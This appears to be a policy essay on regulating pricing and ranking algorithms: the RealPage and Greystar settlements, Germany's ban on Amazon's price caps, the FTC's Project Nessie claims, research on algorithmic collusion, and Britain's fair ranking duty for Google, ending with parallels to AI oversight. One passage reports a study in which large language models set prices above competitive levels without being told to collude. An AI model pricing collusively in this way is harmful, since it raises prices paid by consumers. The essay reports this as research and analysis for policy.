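The institute thought the narrow reading was probably right, and the Justice Department's explanation supports it. But a firm has an incentive to argue for the reading that burdens it least. In 2020 the department had to go back to court to clarify a ten-year-old settlement with Ticketmaster, although it had considered the original terms clear.

The institute also objected that landlords could gather information about their competitors themselves and type it into the software. In a city with a handful of large landlords, this might recreate much of the old data pool. According to the Justice Department's explanation, RealPage can't pass such data on to other landlords and must tell its clients that it isn't seeking any. That should stop the software from spreading the information, but it may not stop the landlord who typed it in from getting a better-informed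 recommendation.

A more basic objection is that landlords may not need each other's private data to raise rents together. Suppose RealPage recommended a 20% increase to every landlord in a city. Each might raise rents by only 10%, knowing that the others had probably received the same advice. Rents would rise even though every landlord had rejected the recommendation. The institute therefore argues that the gap between recommended and actual rents is a better measure of the software's influence than the acceptance rate.

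A landlord with empty flats can still gain by charging less than the others, so this outcome isn't inevitable. Whether landlords undercut each other depends partly on how confident they are that competitors will follow the software's recommendations. The settlement's ban on rewarding acceptance of those recommendations may reduce that confidence a little.

RealPage can also train its models on recent local data if they are public. The institute cites government vacancy figures and Zillow's monthly rental data as examples, and suspects that RealPage accepted the limits on private data because it could work around them. Common Dreams reported that Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, called the settlement a "sham", arguing that using public data to fix prices is still price fixing. RealPage said the terms approved changes it had already made or planned.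 The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, told landlords they could carry on mostly as before.

Two states have passed laws that apply whether the data are public or private. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several owners and then recommends rents. RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that it restricts speech. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms in every industry. It bans using a shared algorithm that draws on competitors' data as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans pressuring another business to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. The ban on pressure is close to the federal terms on acceptance, but the California law's definition of competitor data includes public data.

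The Justice Department received eight public comments on its settlement with RealPage and stood by the deal (*Response to Public Comments*, 2026). It told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem, Perlman reported on 1 May (*Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, 2026). WSOC-TV reported that a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in 2026 and that the state's own case against RealPage was still active.

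### How much did the software raise rents?

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared US apartment buildings that used pricing software with buildings that did not, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024). Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in downturns, which suggests that it helped landlords respond to demand. But when many landlords in an area used the same software, rents were higher than the economists' model of independent pricing predicted, by an estimated average of about $25 a month per apartment.

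In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing software cost tenants in buildings that used it an average of about $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. The large gap between the two estimates is a reason not to rely heavily on either. Both depend on a model of what landlords would have charged independently, which nobody can observe.

The finding about downturns also makes the settlement harder to judge. Training on older, less local data may stop the software from detecting when landlords could raise rents together, but it may also delay its recommendations to cut rents when local demand falls. The Justice Department could find out which effect is larger by comparing rents before and after the settlement in cities where many landlords use RealPage and in cities where few do. The American Antitrust Institute asked the department to keep monitoring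 rents and to reopen the case if they stay too high.

A court has since approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters who sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. That is less than a tenth of the Council's estimate for 2023 alone, although settlements also reflect the risk of losing at trial. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reported that in July 2026 the judge in those cases ruled that five attorneys general could still seek civil fines and injunctions, but not damages for residents covered by the settlements.

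### Greystar and the other landlords

The Justice Department also sued large landlords that used the software, so that they couldn't switch to another product with the same features. The biggest was Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, according to Courthouse News. Greystar settled in August 2025 and agreed to stop using software that relies on competitors' private data. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) made the terms binding on 2 March. Greystar separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million.

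The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* on Greystar explains that the company must accept a monitor if it uses another company's pricing software that has no certificate of compliance. This shifts some of the checking to the vendor, which knows how its product uses data. But the vendor also wants to sell the product, so the certificate's reliability depends on how well the government can check it.

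Later settlements contain stricter limits on training than RealPage's own. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the landlord Willow Bridge, filed in July, bars the company from using another firm's software trained on other owners' private data, however old. But it exempts any product that meets the RealPage terms, so in practice the weaker standard is enough. In September the department proposed a settlement with another landlord, Pinnacle, which would also have to let the government inspect the code of its own pricing software, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

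### Amazon's price caps in Germany

RealPage allegedly helped landlords keep rents high, whereas Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected to Amazon holding other sellers' prices down. Amazon's algorithms and statistical models calculate a maximum price for each of these sellers' offers. According to a preliminary assessment by the Bundeskartellamt (2025), the calculations use current and past prices on Amazon and prices in other online shops, and the caps change frequently.

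Amazon classifies a price above its caps as an error, significantly high, or uncompetitive. If the price is an error, Amazon removes the offer from the marketplace. In the other two cases, it bars the offer from the Buy Box, and may also show it less prominently in search results and exclude it from advertising. It then asks the seller to lower the price to a level it considers appropriate. If every seller exceeds the cap, the product page may have no Buy Box.

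The Bundeskartellamt investigated how the caps worked and surveyed many online sellers. It did not have to prove that Amazon wanted to harm them. It was concerned that Amazon competes with these sellers while limiting their prices by rules it sets at its own discretion and doesn't fully disclose.

A cap can force a seller to choose between selling at a loss and having a much less visible offer. Suppose a seller buys a lamp for €15 and pays €4 for storage and delivery. Amazon also takes a 15% commission, a common rate according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt’s Bonnet*.

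| Price | Commission | Other costs | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €25 | €3.75 | €19 | €2.25 |
| €20 (the cap) | €3.00 | €19 | −€2.00 |

The authority was also concerned about the effect on other online shops. If Amazon matches the lowest outside price across its whole marketplace, a shop that cuts its price may gain few customers before Amazon's price falls too, so it has less reason to cut. Price matching that lowers prices today could therefore weaken the competition that keeps them low.

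On 5 February 2026 the Bundeskartellamt banned Amazon from using price caps or similar mechanisms on its German marketplace, except in narrow cases such as excessive pricing, according to Retail Systems' *German regulator bans Amazon price controls and orders €59m repayment*. The ban covers all three price categories, Linklaters notes. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Told to Drop Price Policy, Pay $70 Million in Germany* (2026) reported that Amazon was also ordered to give up about €59 million, the authority's estimate of what the company had gained from the practice. Unlike a fine, this remedy, called disgorgement, aims to remove the profit from breaking the law. The amount was a first instalment because the conduct was continuing. Amazon announced an appeal, according to Chambers.

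Amazon argues that the caps protect buyers and that without them it would have to promote uncompetitive prices. The Wolters Kluwer article, critical of the decision, makes a similar point. It notes that prices on the site change constantly, with one seller of 44,000 products making almost a million price changes a day. It also argues that the narrow exception might not let Amazon intervene when a seller mistakenly types €199 instead of €19.90, because the seller may not have broken any law.

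Amazon's argument seems right about obvious errors, but it's weaker for offers that merely cost more than in another shop. The formula that selects the Buy Box winner already accounts for price, and Amazon could warn shoppers about a high price without hiding the offer. The authority also suggested that Amazon could encourage lower prices by reducing its fees. In the example, a 5% commission would let the seller match the €20 price and break even, with Amazon bearing some of the cost that the cap puts entirely on the seller.

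An inspector can test the ban most easily on products with only one seller. If that seller raises the price and the Buy Box disappears while everything else stays the same, Amazon is probably still applying a cap. When several sellers compete, an expensive offer may lose because a cheaper one scored higher, which the ban allows. Amazon could also weight price so heavily that the formula worked much like a cap.

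### Project Nessie

According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon used Project Nessie to predict which of its price increases other online stores would match. The algorithm raised those prices and kept them high when the other stores followed. The FTC alleges that this earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. In April 2018, customers bought more than eight million items at prices set by Nessie, for a total of nearly $194 million.

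Raising a price to see whether a competitor follows could be profitable even if the test itself loses money. Suppose Amazon and another store both sell a toy for $20, and each toy costs Amazon $18. Amazon sells 1,000 a week and earns $2,000. It raises its price to $21 for a week, loses half its customers to the other store and earns $1,500. If the other store's software then matches the new price, most customers have nowhere cheaper to go, so Amazon might sell 950 toys a week and earn $2,850. It gives up $500 during the test and earns an extra $850 in every later week. If the other store doesn't follow, Amazon can go back to $20.

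This works without an agreement, and Amazon needs only public prices. The FTC therefore challenges Nessie as an unfair method of competition, not as price fixing. It also alleges that Amazon switched the algorithm off during its Prime Day sales and the holiday season, when it expected more attention from customers and the press, and then switched it back on.

Amazon says the FTC has misunderstood the project. By its account, Nessie was meant to stop automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. Amazon says it tried the algorithm on some products for a few years, found that it didn't work as intended and scrapped it.

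Amazon's records should look different depending on which account is right. An algorithm designed to stop a price war should mostly raise prices that had recently fallen unusually low, often close to or below cost. If Amazon chose products because it expected other stores to follow, and raised prices that were already profitable, the records would support the FTC. The target that engineers gave the model to predict would be especially useful evidence. The case has not yet gone to trial, so no court has decided whether the practice was illegal or ordered a remedy.

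### Banning an input, a rule or a result

An authority can limit a pricing system by banning an input, such as competitors' private data, or a control rule, such as a cap or a hard price floor. It could also ban an outcome, such as rents above a competitive level, but neither the RealPage judgment nor the German decision does this directly.

| What the authority bans | Example | How to check it | How it can fail |
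|---|---|---|---|
| An input | Competitors' private data in rent recommendations | Replace the data and see whether the recommendation changes | Public data serve the same purpose |
| A control rule | Amazon's caps on sellers' prices | Change one price and see whether the system restricts the offer | Another rule or weight has the same effect |
| An outcome | Rents above the competitive level | Compare actual rents with an estimate of competitive rents | The estimate is wrong |

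An input is usually the easiest of these to audit because, as with Amazon's ordering software, an inspector can replace the banned data with false figures and see whether the result changes. The inspector doesn't need to know what the right rent would be.

This test doesn't cover training data, but the inspector can check the age of each lease in RealPage's training records against a fixed limit, such as 12 months.

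Control rules take more judgment. An inspector can easily verify that a price limit is symmetrical, but will find it harder to decide whether RealPage reduced a target number of leases "artificially" or for a sound business reason. The inspector has to understand a rule's purpose as well as confirm that it exists.

An outcome ban would come closest to what renters and shoppers care about, but it would require an estimate of the price under fair competition. If rents in a city rise by 6% after an order, landlords may still be coordinating, or new jobs may have attracted more tenants. A firm also needs to know in advance whether a price is legal. The RealPage judgment deals with these problems partly by regulating inputs and features first, while letting the government return to court if those limits are not enough.

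### How independent algorithms can reach high prices

Prices can be high even if an authority confirms that every firm keeps its data to itself. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and three colleagues, showed how this can happen in a simulated market where each firm had its own learning algorithm. In every round, each algorithm set a price based on previous prices and learned from the resulting profit. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

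The researchers measured the result on a scale from 0 for competitive profits to 1 for the profits of a monopoly:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In experiments with two firms, the algorithms typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. If competitive profit were 100 and monopoly profit 150, a score of 0.8 would mean a profit of 140.

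The algorithms had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one to lower its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a week at the high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that week, but the other retaliates and both earn only 5 a week for the next two weeks before prices recover. Over the three weeks, the firm that undercut earns 25 instead of 30. An algorithm that tries this often enough will learn not to undercut.

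These experiments were much simpler than a real market, and the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on their prices. The profit gain also fell when there were more firms. The learning method matters too. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024) that algorithms reached high prices when they learned only from the prices they had charged, but came much closer to competitive prices when they also estimated what other prices would have earned.

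*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, provides some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. Stations did not disclose when they started using pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had apparently adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations with no nearby competitor, which makes it less likely that they rose elsewhere simply because the software predicted demand better.

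*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, shows that a difference in how quickly sellers change prices can be enough to keep prices high, even if their algorithms don't learn to retaliate. If one store changes its prices once a week and another automatically responds within the hour, the slower store has less reason to offer a discount because it knows its price advantage won't last. This can happen without any agreement between the stores. The Bundeskartellamt raised a similar concern about Amazon's price matching.

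Instructions can also have effects that nobody intended. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had large language models set prices. The models reached prices above the competitive level, although an inspector reading their instructions would have found no order to collude. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of those instructions affected how high the prices went.

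The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed making some pricing algorithms illegal because of how they respond to competitors, whether or not the firms agreed on anything. An authority could run a firm's algorithm in a simulated market, force a competitor to cut its price and see whether the algorithm retaliates. But a competitive algorithm may also cut its price in response, so the authority would have to show that the cut was a punishment, for example because it was larger than the firm needed to win back its customers. The result could also depend on which competing algorithms the authority included in the simulation.

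California's new law applies to an algorithm that two or more businesses use, and New York's applies to software that combines data from several property owners. Neither clearly covers two firms whose separate algorithms track each other's public prices and learn not to compete.

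## Checking compliance while the system keeps changing

If an inspector tests Amazon's Buy Box in March and Amazon retrains the model in April, the results may no longer hold. The inspector therefore has to repeat tests such as reversing an offer's Prime status or feeding false sales figures into a forecast. Someone also has to decide how often to repeat them, what access the inspector gets and who pays.

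Authorities check compliance in different ways. Amazon's commitments use an independent trustee, and the RealPage judgment uses a monitor. The British fair ranking duty relies mostly on self-reporting by Google.

### Trustees, monitors and committees

Amazon chooses and pays its monitoring trustee, but the authority must approve the choice. This spares the authority the cost of a technical team, but it also makes Amazon the trustee's client. The authority can reject a trustee with an obvious conflict of interest, though one who hopes for similar work from other firms may still not want a reputation for being difficult.

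In the EU, sellers and carriers who suspect a breach can complain through a central channel. A seller can see that its offer lost the Buy Box but not why. The trustee can find out why through its access to Amazon's systems, but without complaints it wouldn't know which of millions of Buy Box selections to examine.

RealPage's monitor has an easier job in one respect than someone checking a search ranking, because some of the limits on RealPage are fixed numbers and no such number defines a fair ranking. For example, other landlords' data must be at least 12 months old before RealPage can use it in training. The monitor can run the same check every time RealPage retrains a model, however much the model has changed. The landlord Greystar may or may not have a monitor, depending on which pricing software it chooses.

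In September 2025, a federal judge in Washington provided for a technical committee of experts to help implement and enforce the judgment in the US case over Google's dominance in search. The case was about the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, and the remedy includes sharing some search data with competitors. The committee can help decide how Google shares the data safely, but it doesn't check whether Google ranks websites fairly.

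| Order | Who checks | What they can see | What prompts action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's commitments | A trustee whom the authority approves and Amazon pays | Algorithms and databases, as far as the job requires | The trustee's findings, or complaints from sellers and carriers |
| RealPage judgment | A monitor and the Justice Department | The software's code | A breach, or a government decision within five years that the terms have not fixed the problem |
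| British fair ranking duty | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Google's reports, and anything else the authority demands | Feedback from 50 publishers on one change, or the authority's own concerns |

### What Google must do in Britain

The British duty is the most detailed attempt so far to supervise a ranking that changes every day. The CMA imposed it on 17 June 2026, and Google must comply by 17 December 2026. The duty lasts until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

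The binding text is in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. It requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and to apply the same criteria to its own services as to equivalent ones from other firms. It also lists four things that Google may not take into account about a publisher, which here means anyone who puts content on the web:

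- whether it advertises on Google;
- whether it has any other commercial arrangement with Google;
- whether it has kept its content out of Google's AI features or other services; and
- whether it has exercised legal rights against Google.

The notice doesn't define "objective". LoveHoney Group, a sexual wellness retailer, wanted the criteria to be open to independent verification and audit, but the authority thought the ordinary meaning of "objective" was clear enough. A criterion such as quality still depends on how Google measures it. The four banned considerations are easier to test, with the same kind of rerun that works for Prime status.

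### Notice before a change

Google must publish information about a "material change" before introducing it in the UK. How much notice it must give depends on whether publishers can do anything in response.

A change is "actionable" if the businesses it affects can respond to it, and Google must then give at least 30 business days' notice, or about six weeks. The Competition and Markets Authority gives the example of Google's Site Reputation Abuse Policy, which penalises websites that host another firm's pages to let those pages benefit from the host's good standing. A publisher can respond by removing the pages.

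A "significant and explainable" change may shift rankings a lot without giving publishers anything specific to fix. The authority's examples include BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2019 to understand queries better. The minimum for such changes is 15 business days.

In January the authority had proposed 30 business days for both. DMG Media, a newspaper publisher, asked for one month before routine changes and six months before major ones. Google argued that long delays would hold back improvements and leave users exposed to spam and malware for longer. It accepted 30 days for actionable changes but proposed 15 for the rest, and the authority agreed.

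The shorter period is reasonable if the only purpose of notice is to let publishers edit their pages, but they may also need time to plan. One specialised search company told the Competition and Markets Authority that handling a complex ranking update can take 500 to 1,000 hours of staff time. A 1,000-hour job would occupy about four full-time employees for six weeks, or eight for three weeks. Other publishers said unpredictable rankings made it hard to forecast their revenue.

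Notice also doesn't make the change fairer. A publisher that learns six weeks ahead that it will lose traffic may be able to limit the damage, but it can't make Google reconsider.

### Six months for new features

When Google launches a new search feature, it doesn't yet know how useful people will find it or where it belongs on the page. The duty therefore lets Google place the feature without applying the same criteria to its own and other firms' services, but only for as long as it strictly needs to collect that data, up to a maximum of six months. The other rules still apply during this period, so Google can't use it to punish a publisher for suing it, for example.

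Google asked for the exemption to also cover improvements to existing features, and to be able to extend it by notifying the Competition and Markets Authority instead of asking permission. The authority refused both requests, but Google can apply for approval to test a material improvement or to extend the exemption beyond six months.

These limits make it harder for Google to class a favoured feature as "new" permanently. But Google first decides whether something is a new feature or an improvement, and the authority may not find out until much later. Suppose Google introduces a feature on 1 July 2027 and uses the exemption until the end of the year. The regular report covering that period is not due until 17 July 2028. By then the feature will have been live for more than a year, and people will have got used to it. The authority can ask about it earlier, but only if it notices the feature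 or someone complains.

### Feedback from 50 publishers

Google must let publishers report that a material change has harmed a UK market in a way that the change's stated purpose doesn't explain. If at least 50 different publishers do so within 30 business days of the end of the rollout, Google must send the authority the details within another 15 business days. The authority could therefore wait about nine weeks after a rollout for the details.

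The complaint threshold came from Google. Under the January proposal, Google would have had to study and report on a policy's effects whenever complaints suggested that the policy was causing material harm. Google objected that this was the authority's job, and the authority agreed that it was better placed. That seems right, since a firm is a poor judge of the harm its own policies cause. But the authority now has to do more of the work, and it automatically receives the evidence only when the number of complaints reaches the threshold.

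The number of publishers affected is a poor measure of how serious the harm is. LoveHoney and nine other sexual wellness companies complained about Google's SafeSearch policy. If each had one website, they would count as ten publishers, well short of the threshold of 50, even if every company in the market had complained. But a media company with 50 websites could reach the threshold alone, because the Competition and Markets Authority counts each brand or site separately, even when they belong to the same group.

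The authority excludes feedback that is only about one publisher's position relative to another's or that objects to the purpose of the change. This keeps out the complaints that any ranking change will produce, but it also means a publisher must explain how a whole market has suffered, even though it can usually see only its own traffic.

Even if Google doesn't reach the threshold, the authority can take up a material change on its own initiative, and Google's regular reports must mention changes that drew feedback from even one publisher. A small market would therefore still appear in the record, but probably much later. If Google reaches the threshold, the next step is a discussion about whether the change caused harm and what could reduce it. Google doesn't have to suspend the change in the meantime.

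Publishers that Google has penalised manually can separately ask it to reconsider, and the authority expects a substantive answer within 14 business days except in unusual cases. One publisher had sent six requests over penalties on two sections of its website. Google rejected all six and gave feedback on only one. It lifted one of the penalties after a seventh request.

### Who writes the reports

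Google must appoint a Nominated Officer to monitor its compliance and make sure it reports properly. The officer has to declare that they have taken reasonable steps to check that each report is complete and accurate. This makes it harder for Google to blame a gap in a report on confusion between departments, though the officer still answers to Google as well as to the law.

The Competition and Markets Authority has set the following schedule.

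| Period covered | Report due |
|---|---|
| 17 June to 17 December 2026 | 17 January 2027 |
| 18 December 2026 to 17 June 2027 | 17 July 2027 |
| 18 June 2027 to 17 June 2028, then yearly | 17 July 2028, then yearly |

The first report will cover the preparations and a single day on which the duty applied. It can show that Google has set up the right procedures, but not that they work. The first evidence from a full period of operation is due in July 2027. After that the reports become annual, as long as the authority is generally satisfied.

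Google's report must include supporting data, internal documents and enough explanation for the authority to verify compliance. For each material change, Google must give the purpose, the dates and the largest share of UK search traffic it used for testing before launch. The traffic share lets the authority check that Google isn't labelling a full launch as an experiment. Google must also describe the changes it decided were not material and explain in general terms why.

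The authority plans to make Google publish a summary or a version without the confidential parts. How much publishers can learn from it will depend on what the authority lets Google leave out.

### Why the authority dropped the independent audit

In January the authority wanted an independent expert to carry out and publish a baseline audit. It acknowledged that this would cost more than an internal review. But the problem it wanted to solve was that publishers did not trust Google to follow its own policies, so it saw "an intrinsic value" in having someone else check.

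Google argued against the audit in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026). It said its engineers would have to spend time explaining its systems to an outsider instead of improving Search. It also said that the authority had investigated for a year without finding evidence of unfair ranking, and that publishers would have more reason to trust a review supervised by the authority than one by a private firm that Google had to pay. Google offered to do the audit itself, using methods and measures agreed with the authority.

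Several publishers wanted more outside checking than the authority had proposed. Guardian Media Group pointed out that after one independent audit, Google would go back to investigating itself, and asked for outside assessments to continue. The PPA, which represents magazine and specialist publishers, also called for recurring audits, including checks on whether Google was using rankings to punish publishers. In *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google's general search services*, an unnamed publisher asked for adversarial tests of the rankings themselves, because a description of Google's procedures would not give enough assurance.

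The Competition and Markets Authority dropped the independent audit in June. It said it wanted to monitor Google effectively "without imposing undue costs", and noted that the law already makes Google responsible for demonstrating compliance. It instead asked Google for an implementation plan within a month. Google also has to explain its internal policies, how it will technically monitor and enforce them, and who will oversee the work. The authority will compare this information with the regular reports, feedback from publishers and anything it obtains with its formal powers. It can still commission a report from an independent expert if it has concerns.

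Google's argument about payment is partly right, because an audit firm that depends on its client for future work may be reluctant to criticise it. But Guardian Media Group had suggested a remedy in which the authority would choose the auditor directly and require experience with algorithms, while Google would pay for the audit.

The cost argument looks weaker. In January the authority estimated that the proposed duty would cost Google a total of up to £15 million over five years, or £3 million a year. Google earns between £10 billion and £20 billion a year from search advertising in the UK, so the cost would be at most about 0.03% of that revenue. Engineers' time may matter more to Google than the money, but the authority's decision includes no separate estimate of what the audit would have required.

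Google's point about the lack of evidence is also less persuasive than it sounds, because the authority had not audited the algorithms and so could know little about what an audit would find.

The audit might still have disappointed its supporters, because by June the authority was describing it as a review of Google's internal processes for ranking, not of the rankings themselves. Such a review could have shown whether staff followed the rules when they approved a change, but not necessarily whether rivals' pages appeared lower than equally good pages from Google.

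The main advantage of an audit before 17 December would have been a record of how Google made ranking decisions before the duty applied. If the authority commissions one in 2028, the expert will have to reconstruct this from whatever records Google has kept.

### No agreed measure of success

The law also requires the authority to review whether the duty is effective, which is separate from whether Google obeys it. Google could send every notice on time and answer every complaint without publishers trusting it any more than before.

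The Competition and Markets Authority reports that no response to its consultation proposed a specific metric of effectiveness. The authority plans to rely largely on the views of Google and the businesses affected. Guardian Media Group had suggested that an auditor measure zero-click searches, in which the user doesn't visit another website. That would show how much traffic Google keeps, but the number could rise because Google's AI answers had improved, even if Google ranked every website fairly.

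Checking compliance is difficult partly because the authority has several aims, each of which needs its own measure. It expects the duty to increase confidence in Google's rankings, reduce businesses' costs and limit the damage that ranking changes do to other markets. To measure costs, the authority could ask a fixed group of publishers to record the hours they spend on each major update. If the average fell from 800 hours to 600 after the notice rules began, and the updates were similarly complex, the rules would probably be helping. The authority would need the first figure soon, because the duty is about to apply.

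Surveys can easily measure publishers' confidence in the ranking, but the results are hard to interpret. The authority said in January that the duty could be worthwhile even if Google's systems did not materially change, because publishers might invest more once they believed the ranking was fair. A survey could therefore show success even if the ranking had been fair all along, or if it was still unfair and publishers were wrongly reassured. To distinguish these cases, the authority would need to test the rankings as well as survey publishers.

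Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group critical of Google, argued that the authority had overlooked the need to trial remedies before they take effect. Some parts of the duty would have been simple to trial. For example, Google could have given one group of publishers the proposed notice of a change and another group a shorter version, and the authority could have compared how well each group prepared. A ban on considering commercial deals would be much harder to trial, because nobody outside Google knows whether it considers them now.

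### Thousands of changes a year

Google made at least 4,500 changes to Search in 2023, or about 12 a day. Most were too small to count as material. Google lists only seven major "core updates" for 2024 and four for 2025, although changes to policies and page features can be material too. Requiring six weeks' notice for every change would nearly halt development, so the authority had to decide which changes would require notice.

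Small changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that 100 changes in a year affect hotel searches, and each pushes independent booking sites down by an average of 0.03 places. No single change would produce a significant shift, but together they would move those sites down three places. Some respondents asked the authority to take such cumulative effects into account. The final definition refers to the effect of a change and doesn't mention the combined effect of several.

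An inspector could detect this kind of drift by comparing versions of the system a year apart. Google already runs "hold-back" experiments, which keep a small group of users on an old version after a launch so that engineers can compare the two. The authority could record the results of a fixed set of searches every month to see whether any group of websites had gradually fallen in the rankings. It would then have to find out whether the websites had got worse or the ranking system had changed. Running the old and new versions on the same pages would help it tell which.

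The definition of a material change has another gap. A change to which publishers can't respond is material only if Google can explain it. When engineers retrain a machine-learned model, rankings may shift a great deal for reasons that nobody fully understands. Read literally, such a change might require no notice, and feedback about it would not count towards the 50 publishers. The authority's use of BERT as an example suggests that it expects a general account of what a model is for and why Google is introducing it. That would close most of the gap, as long as Google accepts the same reading. (The authority's interpretation isn't binding. Google can take another approach if it can show that it complies with the notice.)

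Google's descriptions of the changes that it considered immaterial could help here, if the authority checks some of them itself. Suppose Google makes 2,250 changes in six months and ten of them unfairly favour its own services. If the authority examines 50 changes at random, it has about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If it examines 300, the chance rises to about 76%:

1 − (1 − 300/2,250)¹⁰ ≈ 0.76

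Random selection matters because Google could leave out awkward cases, even unintentionally, if it chose the sample itself. It had offered to explain "a sample of representative launches" to the authority each year as part of an alternative to the duty. The authority could further improve its chances of finding such cases by concentrating on changes that affect searches where Google has its own service.

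### Keeping the signals secret

PageRank, Google's best-known ranking signal, shows why the company wants to keep others secret. It treats links from other websites as a sign of quality. Once website owners knew this, some began to buy links. Google now uses other signals to detect bought links. If it published those signals, the same owners would find a way around them.

This is a good reason to keep some signals from the public, but not from an independent inspector. Guardian Media Group accepted that Google could not publish its signals or weights, but argued that keeping them hidden made the ban on discrimination "almost impossible to enforce". It compared the problem with casino games and credit scores, where it said outsiders audit the algorithms. The comparison helps only up to a point, because a casino game has known odds that an auditor can check, whereas people can reasonably disagree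 about which of two web pages is better.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can demand confidential information that Google withholds from publishers, but it has to know what to ask for. According to the CMA's guidance, Google must tell the CMA when it leaves commercially sensitive information out of a public notice, and explain why. The guidance doesn't attach the same duty to information that Google leaves out to prevent manipulation, which could include much of what an inspector would most want to see.

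Hidden signals matter particularly to publishers that want to keep their content out of Google's AI answers. Google is not allowed to use that choice in its ranking, and rerunning the ranking with the choice reversed would show whether Google uses it directly. But the test could miss an indirect effect. If a newspaper opts out, its pages may get fewer visits because they no longer appear in AI answers. If the ranking treats visits as a sign of quality, the newspaper may then drop in ordinary results too, even though no signal records that it opted out.

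The authority has acknowledged, in a related duty on publishers' content, that Google may not be able to control every second-order effect of this kind. The unnamed publisher feared that this would become a loophole, and said it was extremely unlikely to opt out without a guarantee that its ranking would not suffer. A publisher with many similar websites could investigate by opting out a random half of them and comparing how the two groups ranked over the following months. It would not need to know Google's signals, but it would risk losing traffic on half its websites.

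### Relying on Google's own account

The authority may have to use Google's records to settle disputes like the one over Reddit. Some publishers suspected that Google had ranked Reddit's pages higher after the two companies signed a data partnership in February 2024. Google replied that it had already launched an update in November 2023 to favour user-generated content, and that the update was not specific to Reddit.

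The date is evidence against the update being a reward for signing. It isn't conclusive, because the companies may have been negotiating in November, and Google launched another relevant update in August 2024. The authority cites an outside analysis in which Reddit rose from the 78th most visible website in the US to the third. The rise could reflect a commercial favour or a real improvement for people who wanted to read about other people's experiences.

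Comparing Reddit with similar forums that had no deal with Google would be more informative than either side's account. If those forums gained as much from the updates as Reddit did, the partnership probably didn't matter. If Reddit gained far more, the authority would have reason to look at Google's records of why it approved the changes and what its tests measured. Outsiders can attempt the comparison with public data on visibility, but only Google has the records.

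Under the new duty, the Nominated Officer would have to explain how Google kept commercial deals out of its ranking decisions. A written rule separating the staff who negotiate deals from those who approve ranking changes would be some evidence, and records showing that staff followed the rule would be stronger evidence. But an accurate report can still omit a test that nobody asked for.

The authority could fill such gaps with its power to order tests. It could have Google rerun a sample of searches after removing any information about commercial deals. But the authority expects to use its stronger tools, such as an independent expert's report, when it already has concerns. If the first sign of a problem would be in data that only Google holds, those concerns may never arise.

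Companies harmed by a breach, including publishers, can also enforce the duty in court themselves, according to *The tiger awakes* by the law firm Steptoe. This gives Google a reason to comply even when the authority is busy with other cases. But a publisher would still have to prove the breach, and the public version of Google's report may be its only account of the ranking when it decides whether to sue.

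## What carries over to the oversight of AI systems

The authorities that supervise general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, also rely heavily on what developers tell them. Competition authorities have dealt with that problem for decades, but little published work seems to apply their experience to AI. Most of the parallels are therefore inferences from how the two kinds of oversight work.

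### What an overseer would check

AI developers often make their stated objectives public. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models both describe how the models should behave. An overseer can compare such a document with what the model does, much as the Australian court compared Trivago's advertisements with its hotel listings. Specific rules, such as not claiming to have run a test when it hasn't, are easier to check than general ones, such as being helpful.

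The developer then has to train the model toward the objective. Typically, people or other AI models score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Annex XI of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models to document what a model is "designed to optimise for", the reasons for key design choices, and where the training data came from. An antitrust authority usually has to ask for such information case by case. But even an honest developer can only document what it meant to reward, so an overseer also has to observe how the model behaves in tests and in everyday use.

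Developers also make judgment calls that may not appear in any of this evidence. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives the examples of deciding what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

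### The European Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The most advanced models are subject to extra duties because they may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI among these risks.

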